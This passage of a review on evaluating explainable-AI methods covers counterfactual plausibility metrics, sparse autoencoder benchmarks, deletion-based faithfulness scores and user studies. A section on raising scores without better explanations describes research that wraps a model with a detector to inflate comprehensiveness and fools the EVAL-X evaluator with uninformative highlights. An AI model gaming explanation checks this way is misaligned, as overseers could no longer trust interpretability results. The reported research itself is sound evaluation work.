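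When such metrics disagree, it can be hard to tell which is right. On the HELOC data, every PPCEF counterfactual reached the density threshold, but their average local outlier factor was about 65 million (a normal value is close to 1). Counterfactuals built from real cases had a factor of 1.10, but only 54% of them reached the threshold. Almost every method had enormous outlier factors on this dataset, so the cause may be a quirk of the data, such as many identical records, rather than absurd counterfactuals.

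### Whether each new method needs a user study

Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, defend computed evaluation more strongly. They compare an explanation system to software, which engineers test piece by piece before testing the whole. One piece extracts information from the model and another presents it to people. A new algorithm for a familiar type of explanation, such as counterfactuals, changes only the first piece. They argue that researchers should check the new algorithm by computation and that repeated user studies are "superfluous", because counterfactuals as a type have already been tested with people.

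This argument is partly persuasive. User studies are too expensive to use for finding out that an algorithm returns invalid counterfactuals, and faulty output could distort their results. If a study has already shown that applicants want no more than three changes, a new algorithm that proposes two hardly needs another study to confirm that preference.

Testing whether counterfactuals help people in general doesn't show which counterfactuals people find plausible. Keane and colleagues note that the studies showing a general benefit used examples that changed a single feature, so they don't show how people respond to several changes. Sokol and Vogt also propose computing "user-centred" technical properties, but each property needs a bridging assumption that links it to people's judgments. They warn that results from user studies often don't transfer between settings, which makes it harder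 to rely on old studies for a new algorithm in a new setting.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Sokol and Vogt's division of labour would work well if experiments had established which computed properties matter to which users. It would then also meet the condition that Doshi-Velez and Kim set for evaluation without people. But researchers have mostly not run those experiments for plausibility.

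Keane and colleagues themselves recommend proxy metrics for now. With about 100 methods in the literature, researchers need a way to compare them, and a shared set of scores is better than each designer choosing their own. They propose L1 and L2 distance, the number of changed features, the distance relative to real neighbours, and the share of test cases for which a method finds a "good" counterfactual, as well as the local outlier factor for catching bad counterfactuals.

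This proposal is consistent with their criticism as long as the scores are used only to compare methods, not as evidence about users. They also list studies that would test the bridging assumptions directly by examining which distance best matches people's judgements, how many changes people accept, and whether people notice when a counterfactual is out-of-distribution.

Their proposals are still partly circular. For now, they would count a counterfactual as "good" if it changes at most three features. Keane and Smyth, who had argued that good counterfactuals change only one or two features, set the limit at two in an earlier version of this measure.

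### A parallel in sparse autoencoders

A similar problem has come up in research on the inner workings of language models. A sparse autoencoder breaks down a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to a meaningful concept. Their goal is therefore closer to faithfulness than to plausibility, but they too have relied on proxies.

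In its basic form, training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · ‖h‖₁

where x is the original activation, x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and h lists how strongly each feature is active. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second rewards sparsity. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, report that most work on improving these autoencoders mainly measures whether reconstruction has improved at a given sparsity.

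For example, an autoencoder with unlimited features could assign a separate feature to every possible activation. It would reconstruct every activation perfectly with only one active feature at a time, but it would give no insight into the model because it would only list the activations without showing any structure they share.

Karvonen and colleagues tested more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs on eight metrics. The Matryoshka design, which learns features at several levels of detail, did best on five of the metrics, including several that test whether separate concepts have separate features. But it was slightly worse than the leading designs at combining sparsity with reconstruction, so a researcher who used only those two standard measures would have chosen a different design.

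Artificial data allows a more direct check because the true features are known. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated activations from 3,200 features they had chosen, then trained four sparse autoencoder designs to find them. In the more realistic of two settings, all four explained about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%.

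They then returned to a real language model and trained autoencoders with some components held at or near random values. These should have learned much less, but they scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing the model's knowledge. A high score must therefore be about as likely for a partly random autoencoder as for a fully trained one, so it is little evidence of what the autoencoder has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomized the language model instead of the autoencoder. In many settings the scores were again similar, although the gap was wider for small models.

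More varied metrics are an obvious remedy, but they also need testing. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six of the evaluations in SAEBench and concluded that researchers should stop using two. At some settings, autoencoders scored worse on both the longer they trained. Both were among the metrics on which Matryoshka led in the 2025 results, so the case for that design is now somewhat weaker. The most reliable metric in the audit uses 113 datasets, up from 5 in an older version, but even it was poor at distinguishing variants of the same design.

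## Whether measures of faithfulness are circular too

Measures of faithfulness can be circular too, even though they test an explanation against the model itself. Unlike proxy metrics for plausibility, they don't require assumptions about what people find convincing. For example, if an explanation names a word as important, researchers can delete the word and see how the model's output changes. But nobody has a correct explanation to compare with, so the score depends on how the researchers alter the input and what they count as a good result. A method that makes the same choices has an advantage, as ECCCo had on its own unfaithfulness score.

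### Scoring an explanation by deleting words

Suppose a model gives the review "Wonderful, funny film" a 0.95 probability of being positive. Its output changes as follows when researchers delete words:

| Words left | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| wonderful, funny, film | 0.95 |
| wonderful, funny | 0.93 |
| wonderful, film | 0.75 |
| funny, film | 0.60 |
| wonderful | 0.74 |
| funny | 0.59 |
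| film | 0.51 |
| none | 0.50 |

Let f(x) be the probability of the model's original answer for an input x with L words. An explanation ranks the words by importance. Write x₋ₖ for the input without its k most important words, and x₊ₖ for those k words alone. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, define the two most widely used measures as

comprehensiveness = 1/(L + 1) · Σₖ [f(x) − f(x₋ₖ)]

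sufficiency = 1/(L + 1) · Σₖ [f(x) − f(x₊ₖ)]

where k runs from 0 to L. Higher comprehensiveness is better, because the model should lose confidence when it loses the words that mattered. Lower sufficiency is better, because those words alone should nearly restore its confidence. Some papers delete or keep one fixed set of words instead of averaging, and some reverse the sign of sufficiency.

The ranking "wonderful, funny, film" has a comprehensiveness of (0 + 0.35 + 0.44 + 0.45) / 4 = 0.31 and a sufficiency of (0.45 + 0.21 + 0.02 + 0) / 4 = 0.17. The reverse ranking has a comprehensiveness of 0.17 and a sufficiency of 0.31, so it is worse on both.

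Deletion rank correlation uses only single deletions. Researchers delete each word in turn, record how far the probability falls, and compare the order of these drops with the order of the explanation's numbers. If there are no ties, the score is Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (L(L² − 1))

Here dᵢ is the difference between a word's rank by the size of the drop and its rank in the explanation. Deleting "wonderful" lowers the probability by 0.35, "funny" by 0.20 and "film" by 0.02. An explanation that ranked "funny" first, "wonderful" second and "film" third would score 1 − 12/24 = 0.5.

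Occlusion is an explanation method that defines a word's importance as the drop in the model's score when that word is deleted. For this review it returns 0.35, 0.20 and 0.02. The metric calculates the same three numbers and correlates them with the explanation, so the result is 1. It would be 1 for any other model and review, unless all the drops were equal, so the test could not have produced evidence against occlusion.

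A perfect score doesn't guarantee that the explanation identifies the main reasons. Suppose the review is "Great, superb film" and either compliment is enough for a positive answer. Deleting "great" lowers the probability of that answer by 0.01, "superb" by 0.02 and "film" by 0.03, while deleting both compliments lowers it by 0.45. Occlusion ranks "film" first and still gets a correlation of 1. Comprehensiveness is less vulnerable to this problem because it also deletes several words at once.

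### Searching for the explanation with the best score

Zhou and Shah say that an explanation solves a metric if no other explanation of the same input scores higher. They state a theorem that occlusion solves both deletion rank correlation and a metric that checks whether deleting the top-ranked word changes the model's answer. The result for the second metric seems to hold strictly only when there are two possible answers. Suppose there are three, and the model's answer has a probability of 0.40. Deleting one word might leave probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, so the answer stays the same, while deleting another might leave 0.38, 0.42 and 0.20, so the answer changes. Occlusion would rank the first word higher because deleting it lowers the probability of the original answer more.

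For comprehensiveness and sufficiency, a computer has to search. Both scores depend only on the order of the words, but a sentence of 19 words, the average length in Zhou and Shah's data, has about 10¹⁷ possible orders. The search is feasible because each term in the sums depends only on which words are in the top k, so the computer can build the order from the top. If it aims for comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, each term is f(x₊ₖ) − f(x₋ₖ). The procedure, called beam search, works like this for "Wonderful, funny film":

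1. Try each word in first place and calculate its term. "Wonderful" gets 0.74 − 0.60 = 0.14, "funny" gets 0.59 − 0.75 = −0.16, and "film" gets 0.51 − 0.93 = −0.42.
2. Keep the best B partial rankings. If B is 1, only the ranking that starts with "wonderful" remains.
3. Extend each remaining ranking with every unused word and add the new term. "Funny" in second place adds 0.93 − 0.51 = 0.42, and "film" adds 0.75 − 0.59 = 0.16, so "funny" comes second.
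4. Repeat until every word has a place, then return the ranking with the highest total.

Finally, the computer shifts all the importance values equally so that words that count against the answer tend to have negative values. Beam search can miss the best ranking because a ranking that scores poorly at first sometimes scores well in the end. A larger B makes missing it less likely.

Zhou and Shah used a B of 100 to explain a model that classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative:

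| Explanation method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 | 0.469 |
| Random ranking | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 |

The search was also slightly faster than LIME, taking 4.37 seconds per explanation compared with 4.75. With B set to 1, it took 0.38 seconds and still scored 0.697. If comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure the quality of an explanation, Zhou and Shah see no reason to use anything but the search.

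### A metric for every method

The connection also works in the other direction. Take any explanation method, write d(x) for its explanation of the input x, and score every other explanation e by

−‖e − d(x)‖

This score is the negative distance between the two explanations, so the chosen method gets 0, the highest possible score. Zhou and Shah call this the duality of definition and evaluation, meaning that any idea of what makes a feature important can be used either to produce explanations or to score them.

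Distance from LIME would be a biased metric for comparing attribution methods, because LIME would get the best score. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) argues that a deletion metric, though it seems more neutral, is also an attribution method. If it deletes one word at a time, it is the same as occlusion. A high score then shows that two attribution methods agree, but not whether either is faithful.

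They demonstrated this with three methods on a sentiment classifier. Occlusion deletes a word. Marg replaces it with likely alternatives, which it gets from a language model. HEDGE splits the text into phrases and scores each phrase with the other words blanked out. Ju and colleagues then varied how the metric altered the text (higher scores are better):

| What the metric does | Occlusion | Marg | HEDGE |
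|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes important words | 0.541 | 0.477 | 0.466 |
| Replaces important words with likely alternatives | 0.378 | 0.391 | 0.324 |
| Blanks out unimportant words | 0.935 | 0.928 | 0.978 |

Each explanation method scores best when the metric alters the text in roughly the way the method does. The same three methods won under a second scoring formula. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* reports that many metrics were by-products of new explanation methods, so designers have had many chances to benefit from this similarity.

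The circularity is milder than with plausibility. A comprehensiveness of 0.740 means that the model's confidence falls quickly when we delete certain words, whereas a distance score can be perfect without giving us any information about people. If "faithful" just means "predicts the effect of these deletions", the search finds the most faithful ranking and optimizing the score is fine. The reasoning becomes circular when researchers use the score as evidence for a further claim, such as that the model used those words to classify the complete review.

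### Whether the optimized explanations are any good

If optimizing these metrics makes them worse measures, an effect known as Goodhart's law, the search should find explanations that exploit quirks of the two formulas and do badly on other tests. Zhou and Shah looked for this and mostly didn't find it:

| Explanation method | Answer changes when the top word is deleted | Share of words to delete before the answer changes | Deletion rank correlation |
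|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 25.0% | 25.2% | 0.438 |
| LIME | 25.5% | 28.1% | 0.527 |
| SHAP | 23.0% | 36.1% | 0.369 |
| Occlusion | 26.4% | 40.6% | 1.000 |

The search did best on the share of words that had to be removed, where lower is better, and was competitive on the other two metrics. On a fourth metric, which measures whether the model's confidence rises steadily as words return from least to most important, a random ranking beat every method. Zhou and Shah blame the metric, because a good ranking puts words that count against the answer last, so those words return first and confidence falls before it rises.

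They also shuffled the rankings by varying amounts. If the search had relied on unusual combinations of words, small changes in the order should have sharply lowered its scores. Its comprehensiveness score fell a little faster than the other methods' scores but was still the highest after a lot of shuffling.

These results are good evidence against crude overfitting. But all the tests so far involve deleting words from the same sentences and observing the same model, so any flaw in deletion would affect them all. Zhou and Shah also ran two other kinds of test. On models trained to rely on planted words, the search did about as well as the other methods. It also came second to LIME in matching the sentiment scores people had given individual words. The second test assumes that the model relies on the same words people would, which can be badly wrong. For example, Ju and colleagues trained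 a model to answer multiple-choice questions about a text and then deleted the questions. The model kept its original answer 64% of the time.

### Inputs unlike anything in the training data

A sentiment classifier is trained on complete reviews. After researchers delete half the words, the input may be a string like "the of badly whole", which is out-of-distribution. The model's confidence can then fall because important information is missing or because the input is strange, and a deletion score doesn't distinguish between these causes.

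*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* masked pixels in photographs in order of importance and measured how fast the score for the correct class fell, counting a faster fall as better. Masking random pixels lowered the score faster than following Grad-CAM, a popular method that highlights connected regions, apparently because scattered holes disrupt the model more than one solid patch. Masking random pixels within a region chosen using Grad-CAM lowered the score faster than either method alone. The result therefore depends on both where the masked pixels are and how scattered they are, but only their location is evidence of which parts of the picture the model used.

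Subtracting sufficiency from comprehensiveness removes part of the problem. In Zhou and Shah's results, a random ranking scores 0.218 on comprehensiveness and 0.212 on sufficiency, so the difference is only 0.006, although the comprehensiveness score alone might look like modest success. Damage that is the same whichever words are deleted contributes equally to both scores, so it cancels. The subtraction can't remove damage that depends on the pattern of the deletions, such as the extra effect of leaving scattered gaps in the text.

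Other remedies also have drawbacks. Researchers can retrain the model on inputs with the important features removed, but then they are testing a different model from the one they wanted to explain. They can also fill the gaps with likely words, but a second model has to supply those words, and its assumptions affect the score, much as REVISE's autoencoder affects its counterfactuals.

Instead of deleting words, some researchers replace a few with synonyms and check whether the explanation stays the same. Ju and colleagues object that the model's reasoning may have changed too. They trained a classifier that first selects some words from a review and then classifies the review using only those words. For 32% of the reviews, they could reword about a tenth of the text so that the model gave the same answer but selected completely different words. A faithful explanation should change in such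 cases, but a stability test would penalize the change.

### How to raise the scores without better explanations

Because incomplete reviews look different from real ones, a model can treat them differently. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* describes how to exploit this. The researchers trained a detector to distinguish complete reviews, highlighted words on their own, and reviews with the highlighted words removed. They then wrapped the original model in a program that follows three rules:

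- For a complete review, return the original model's output.
- For highlighted words alone, report full confidence in the answer that they were meant to explain.
- For a review without its highlighted words, report no confidence in that answer.

Each explanation method highlighted the 10% of words it ranked highest. On film reviews, the wrapper raised the comprehensiveness of one method's highlights from 0.18 to 0.89, although the highlights barely changed and accuracy on complete reviews stayed the same. It raised the comprehensiveness of random highlights from 0.01 to 0.65, above the best result without the wrapper, LIME's 0.38.

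This doesn't contradict Zhou and Shah's results, because they kept the model fixed and optimized the explanation, whereas the wrapper changes the model and leaves the explanation alone. Optimizing comprehensiveness therefore seems fairly safe when nobody designed the model to pass the test, but it is much less safe when a company both trains the model and reports the score. Ju and colleagues reply to similar attacks that anyone who inspected the model's structure would notice the added part. That is true of a wrapper, but the behavior would be harder to notice if a single network had learned it.

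Optimizing explanations for a metric can also raise their scores without making them more faithful. The same paper examines EVAL-X, which gives the highlighted words to a separate model and checks whether it can identify the right label. This evaluator is trained on randomly masked text, so it should be able to handle incomplete reviews. EVAL-X is meant to catch systems whose highlights only signal an answer they have already chosen. The paper gets around this check by taking the original model's answer and highlighting the words in the review most typical of that answer in the training data. The evaluator was right 83.7% of the time with 10 highlighted words and 92.4% with 100, almost matching the original model's 92.5%. EVAL-X didn't flag the highlights, even though they contained no information about how the original model had reached its answer.

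The difference may be due to which model's outputs the metric uses. Comprehensiveness depends on the outputs of the model being explained, so a search that raises it has to find words that affect that model. The EVAL-X score depends on another model's outputs, so an explanation can score well without reflecting the model it is supposed to explain.

### How often the measures disagree

If several metrics measured the same thing, they should mostly agree about which explanations are best. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *M4*, compared five metrics across image and text models:

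- Comprehensiveness, under another name.
- The difference between comprehensiveness and sufficiency, also under another name.
- Infidelity, the average squared error when an attribution predicts how random changes to the input will affect the output.
- Consensus, the similarity between an explanation of one model and the average of the same method's explanations of several models.
- Recovery of artificial patches that the researchers had trained models to rely on.

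The correlations were mostly weak. Comprehensiveness correlated at only 0.29 with the difference score, although it is one of the two parts of that score. Its correlations with infidelity and consensus were close to zero. The strongest correlation was −0.59, between infidelity and consensus. The negative sign means these two measures tend to agree, because lower infidelity is better.

No method scored best on every metric. For one image model, Grad-CAM did best on the difference score, consensus and patch recovery, while two other methods did best on comprehensiveness and infidelity. Random pixels scored 0.599 on comprehensiveness, close to Grad-CAM's 0.628, but their difference score was only 0.008, compared with 0.424 for Grad-CAM. Li and colleagues note that LIME may have done well on text partly because its calculations overlap with two of the metrics.

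The consensus score is the hardest of the five to defend as a measure of faithfulness. A method that ignored the models and drew the same heatmap for all of them would get a perfect score.

Faithfulness metrics also disagree outside images and text. In *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023) found this for models that classify rows of a table, such as a lender's model. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) used two recent faithfulness metrics to rank explanations that language models wrote about their own answers, then used the top ones as examples in prompts. The two metrics often ranked different explanations highest, and the choice of explanations affected how accurately models answered new questions.

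### Error or different questions

Shanklin and colleagues give a precise definition of such conflicts. Two measures are "rank-non-equivalent" if, for some model and input, there are two explanations that they rank in opposite orders. In their example, a model has four features that are either on or off. Its score is 20 with all of them on, and switching them off one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. For comprehensiveness and sufficiency, each attribution counts as naming its two highest-valued features:

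| Attribution | Features named | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution is best on one measure. The top one has an infidelity of zero because its values exactly match the drops in score when each of the four features is switched off alone. Those drops are small for features 3 and 4, but switching both off leaves only features 1 and 2, which give a score of 1. Keeping only features 2 and 3 gives a score of 7.

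None of these numbers involves any measurement error. To show where the differences come from, Shanklin and colleagues split a faithfulness measure into three components:

- Comparisons: the changed inputs on which researchers run the model.
- Assessment: the kind of response that counts in the explanation's favor.
- Aggregation: the way researchers combine the results into one score.

Comprehensiveness compares the original input with one that lacks the features the explanation names, and scores the explanation higher if the model's confidence drops a lot. Sufficiency keeps only those features and scores the explanation higher if confidence drops little. Infidelity makes random changes to the input and scores the explanation higher if it accurately predicts how the model's output changes. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight existing measures in this form without changing how any of them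 ranks explanations.

On one view, measures of faithfulness mostly test different things. Comprehensiveness tests whether the output depended on the named features, and sufficiency tests whether those features were enough to produce it. On this view, researchers should justify a measure by how people will use the explanation, rather than look for a single correct measure.

This argument is convincing for comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but its framework only admits measures that judge an explanation by the model's outputs on the original and changed inputs. That excludes measures based on the model's internals, so it's not surprising that the remaining eight share one idea of faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues mention a rival idea, that the model's internal computation has to run through the explanation, but none of the eight measures tests it.

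Some disagreements do look like error. Deleting a word and replacing it with likely alternatives are both ways to estimate what the model would do without that word. When the two give different winners, as in Ju and colleagues' experiment, at least one is probably a poor approximation. It also looks like error when random pixels score nearly as well as Grad-CAM on comprehensiveness, since nobody thinks random pixels answer a different question. Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether choosing what replaces a deleted feature is part of defining the question or part of measuring the answer.

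A practical check is to write down the claim each measure tests. The lender's model subtracts debt from income, so both of these claims are true: "a change of 1 thousand in debt matters as much as a change of 1 thousand in income" and "this applicant's income of 30 contributed more than their debt of 10." A metric that sets features to zero will score the second higher, but that is no reason to call the first unfaithful. If two measures test the same claim and still disagree, one of them needs fixing.

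Shanklin and colleagues apply this approach to the refusal notices that the Wells Fargo researchers' procedure would produce. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The procedure splits the joint effect into 2 for each factor, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Correcting the credit-use figure alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If that figure was a mistake in the applicant's file, the notice would give them no reason to check it.

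Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this case but fail in another. If either of two faults is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one changes nothing, so both would appear not to matter. The lender therefore has to decide, independently of any faithfulness score, whether the notice should divide up responsibility for the refusal or help applicants find errors and improve their chances.

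## How people judge and use counterfactuals

The lender cannot learn from any faithfulness score whether applicants find a nearby counterfactual more convincing than a typical one. The bridging assumption, that a computed score tracks what people think, needs a separate test. Researchers have tested it by asking people to rate counterfactuals, choose between them, make their own or learn from them.

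### Computed scores and people's ratings

*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test, because it compares metric scores with people's ratings of the same counterfactuals. It used 85 counterfactuals from three models, which predicted whether a mushroom is edible, how obese a person is and whether a patient has heart disease. Each of the 167 participants saw 12 counterfactuals as tables with the changes highlighted. They rated on a four-point scale whether the model's prediction was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. About 24 participants rated each counterfactual.

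The answers to the five questions mostly rose and fell together, so the researchers averaged them into an overall rating and compared it with seven computed scores. Six scores, including the number of changed features, the distance from the original and the distance from the training data, had correlations between −0.1 and 0.1 with the rating. The exception was the trust score:

trust score = distance to the nearest examples of any other class / distance to the nearest examples of the predicted class

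For example, a counterfactual at a distance of 6 from the nearest refused applicants and 2 from the nearest approved ones has a trust score of 3. The correlation between trust scores and ratings was 0.307 (p = 0.004), so the trust score accounts for about 9% of the variation in the ratings.

The results differed between the datasets:

| Dataset | Counterfactuals | Main correlations with ratings |
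|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 30 | −0.38 to −0.64, for features changed, both distances and diversity |
| Obesity | 30 | 0.37 to 0.52, for trust score, diversity and completeness |
| Heart disease | 25 | None |

Diversity measures how independent the changed features are of one another, and completeness measures how many of the model's most important features the counterfactual changes. Diversity correlated negatively with the ratings for mushrooms and positively for obesity. Opposite relationships can cancel out when researchers combine the datasets, so a score with an overall correlation near zero may still be related to the ratings in some of them. Some of the variation is probably chance, because with 30 counterfactuals, correlations between unrelated quantities typically differ from zero by about 0.2.

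The signs of the correlations are also ambiguous, though this doesn't affect how weak they are. Liedeker and colleagues interpret a positive correlation as a preference for higher scores, but their scale runs from 1 for "Definitely Yes" to 4 for "Definitely No", and they don't mention reversing it. The average answer about understandability was 1.87, the lowest of the five, which makes more sense if low numbers are favorable. If the correlations were calculated without reversing the scale, participants preferred mushroom counterfactuals with more and larger changes, and gave worse ratings to counterfactuals with higher trust scores.

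The researchers then checked whether several scores together could predict the ratings. They tried all 127 combinations with five types of prediction model and calculated

R² = 1 − (squared errors of the predictions) / (squared errors from always guessing the average)

A perfect model has an R² of 1, and a model with a negative R² predicts worse than guessing the average. The mean R² was −0.47 for the best type of model and −1.25 for linear regression. For satisfaction with the heart disease explanations, the best combination used three scores and reached 0.33, and adding more scores made the predictions worse. The 0.33 may be partly luck, since it is the best of 127 attempts on 25 counterfactuals.

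These failures are weaker evidence than they seem. Each prediction model learned from only 20 to 24 counterfactuals, and with so few examples, a model with several inputs can easily do worse than guessing even if the inputs are informative. Within a single dataset, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more. Liedeker and colleagues reply that a score would need a strong correlation to be a useful substitute for human judgement. That seems right, but noise in the ratings also weakens correlations, and the averaged ratings were only modestly reliable. If half of the variation in those ratings were noise, a true correlation of 0.5 would show up as about 0.35.

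All 85 counterfactuals also came from one method, Van Looveren and Klaise's, which already tries to keep them close to the original and to a prototype. The researchers chose a varied sample, but it probably included few bizarre or very distant counterfactuals. People might not care whether a counterfactual changes two features or three, but still strongly dislike one that changes twenty.

### Feasibility and the number of changes

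Computed scores may also do badly because they leave out things that people care about. Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, tried to predict satisfaction from people's own ratings instead. They used data from 206 people, 10 of whom they excluded, who had rated 30 counterfactuals for overall satisfaction and seven other qualities. In one, a woman who left education after high school would need a bachelor's degree to earn an above-average salary. The best-fitting formula was roughly

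satisfaction = 0.18 + 0.36 × feasibility + 0.36 × trust + 0.17 × completeness + smaller terms

Feasibility is how realistic and achievable the changes seem. Trust here is the belief that the changes would bring about the outcome, not the computed trust score. If someone rates a counterfactual one point higher on feasibility and the same on everything else, the formula predicts 0.36 points more satisfaction. The seven ratings together explained about 76% of the variation in satisfaction, or 58% without feasibility and trust.

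These percentages probably overstate how much the separate qualities matter. The same person gave all eight ratings, so a good or bad first impression could have influenced them all. *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2024), which introduced the data, reports that nearly all the ratings were correlated and suggests that people grade an explanation as a whole. The researchers also altered some counterfactuals to cover a wide range of quality, which makes satisfaction easier to predict. The formula doesn't provide a proxy metric either, because people still have to rate how feasible the changes seem.

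Domnich and colleagues also found that rating patterns differed with medical experience (p = 0.016) and machine-learning experience (p = 0.030). But they tested six background characteristics, and neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons.

People do not always prefer counterfactuals with the fewest changes. According to Keane and colleagues, a group at the University of Ulm varied the number of changed features over a series of studies and found that people rated counterfactuals with two or three changes much better than those with one. Förster, Klier and colleagues (2020), from the same group, tested explanations from several methods on 164 participants in *Evaluating Explainable Artifical Intelligence* and found that concreteness, coherence and relevance were decisive. The group then built a search for coherent counterfactuals, described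 in *Capturing Users’ Reality* (Förster, Hühn and colleagues, 2021). Delaney and colleagues report that people rated the group's counterfactuals as more typical, realistic and suitable than those from Wachter and colleagues' search.

People may find a single change too small to explain a decision. Domnich and colleagues cite experiments by Zemla and colleagues in which people preferred explanations that gave several causes for everyday events. The applicant the lender refused might therefore prefer "earn 2.5 thousand more and owe 2.5 thousand less" to "earn 5 thousand more", although the second is sparser.

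### How hard a change is for a particular person

The feasibility of a change varies from person to person, but a standard distance formula scores the same change identically for everyone. In *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024) tested with 362 participants whether people are more willing to accept a suggested change when the distance is smaller. According to *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, by Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, acceptance in that study did not correlate with either distance or sparsity.

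Choudhury and colleagues ran two experiments. In a pilot, 20 people imagined that a lender had refused them a loan and chose between two counterfactuals in each of 20 cases. One was closer by ordinary distance, and the other was closer by a distance that gave more weight to features the researchers considered hard to change. Participants chose the first in 63.81% of cases. Chance would give 50%, so the result mainly shows that the researchers' guesses about effort were poor. One participant, for example, would rather have moved from a private-sector job to a government one than ask for a smaller loan. The researchers instead present the result as a failure of ordinary distance.

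For the main study, the researchers estimated the weights from people's choices. Each of 41 participants first chose between counterfactuals in 25 cases, and the researchers used those choices to calculate a personal weight wᵢ for every feature:

weighted distance = Σ wᵢ · |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| / rangeᵢ

Suppose income and debt have the same range, and an applicant finds it twice as hard to cut debt as to raise income. Earning 5 thousand more and owing 5 thousand less are then equally close by ordinary distance, but owing less is twice as far when distance is weighted by difficulty.

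In a later session, participants saw 15 new pairs in which one counterfactual was closer by ordinary distance and the other by their personal weights. They chose the one that matched their weights 80.2% of the time, and only two people usually chose the one closer by ordinary distance. This test is not circular, because the new choices could have contradicted the weights.

Participants also had limits on the changes they would accept. One ruled out any income increase above 20% because it would mean changing jobs. A model that combined such limits with the weights correctly predicted 27 of 32 choices (84.4%), but those choices came from the study that had inspired the model. People chose rounded values about half the time, so rounding made no difference.

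The researchers recruited participants partly through student mailing lists and personal contacts, and no real loans were at stake. They also asked which change participants would be more willing to act on, a question about advice rather than how well a counterfactual explains the refusal.

*Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* (Kölmel, Becker and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of letting people set their own weights, using 64 non-experts. One group explored counterfactuals with fixed settings, another had settings that the computer varied at random, and a third could adjust the weights and exclude features. The groups did not differ in satisfaction or in how well they understood the model, and the group with control reported the most mental demand and frustration. With about 21 people per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

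Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues (2026) write in *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse* that the formulas for estimating the effort of acting on a counterfactual still lack serious benchmarking.

### How people correct a misread image

Delaney and colleagues asked people to make counterfactuals themselves. They trained a neural network that classified 98.9% of handwritten digits correctly, then used 50 of the 107 images it misclassified. For each image, 42 computer science students learned the network's answer and the correct one, then drew or erased lines to "help the program correctly label the image". The researchers told half of the students to make the smallest changes needed. In a pilot with more complex images, five people edited 30 misclassified drawings of things such as helicopters and pizzas.

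The researchers compared the students' edits with counterfactuals from four methods. The students, including those told to change as little as possible, changed the digits more than three of the methods did. The fourth method, REVISE, made larger changes than the students by L1 distance and similar ones by L2 distance. The students' digits were also closest to prototypes of the correct class, as measured by how similarly the network would learn from the edited digit and the prototype.

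Other measures of typicality gave a less consistent picture for the digits:

| Source of the counterfactual | Network's confidence (higher is better) | IM1 (lower is better) | Local outlier factor (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues' search | 0.62 | 1.01 | 0.04 |
| CEM | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Van Looveren and Klaise's method | 0.66 | 1.01 | 0.08 |
| REVISE | 0.33 | 1.04 | 0.32 |
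| Students | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.06 |

The network was far more confident about the students' digits, but IM1 scores hardly differed between the sources, and two methods scored better than the students on the local outlier factor.

Each method produced one counterfactual per digit, while the students produced 42, so the researchers averaged the students' images before comparing them with the methods' images. Averaging can't explain why the students' edits were large, because the average image is never further from the original than the individual images are on average. But averaging smooths out individual quirks, so the average image may look more typical than most of the students' edits.

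The drawings show the difference more clearly. When the network mistook a helicopter for a mushroom, people added rotor blades. REVISE failed to produce a counterfactual, and the other methods changed a few pixels in ways a viewer would barely notice.

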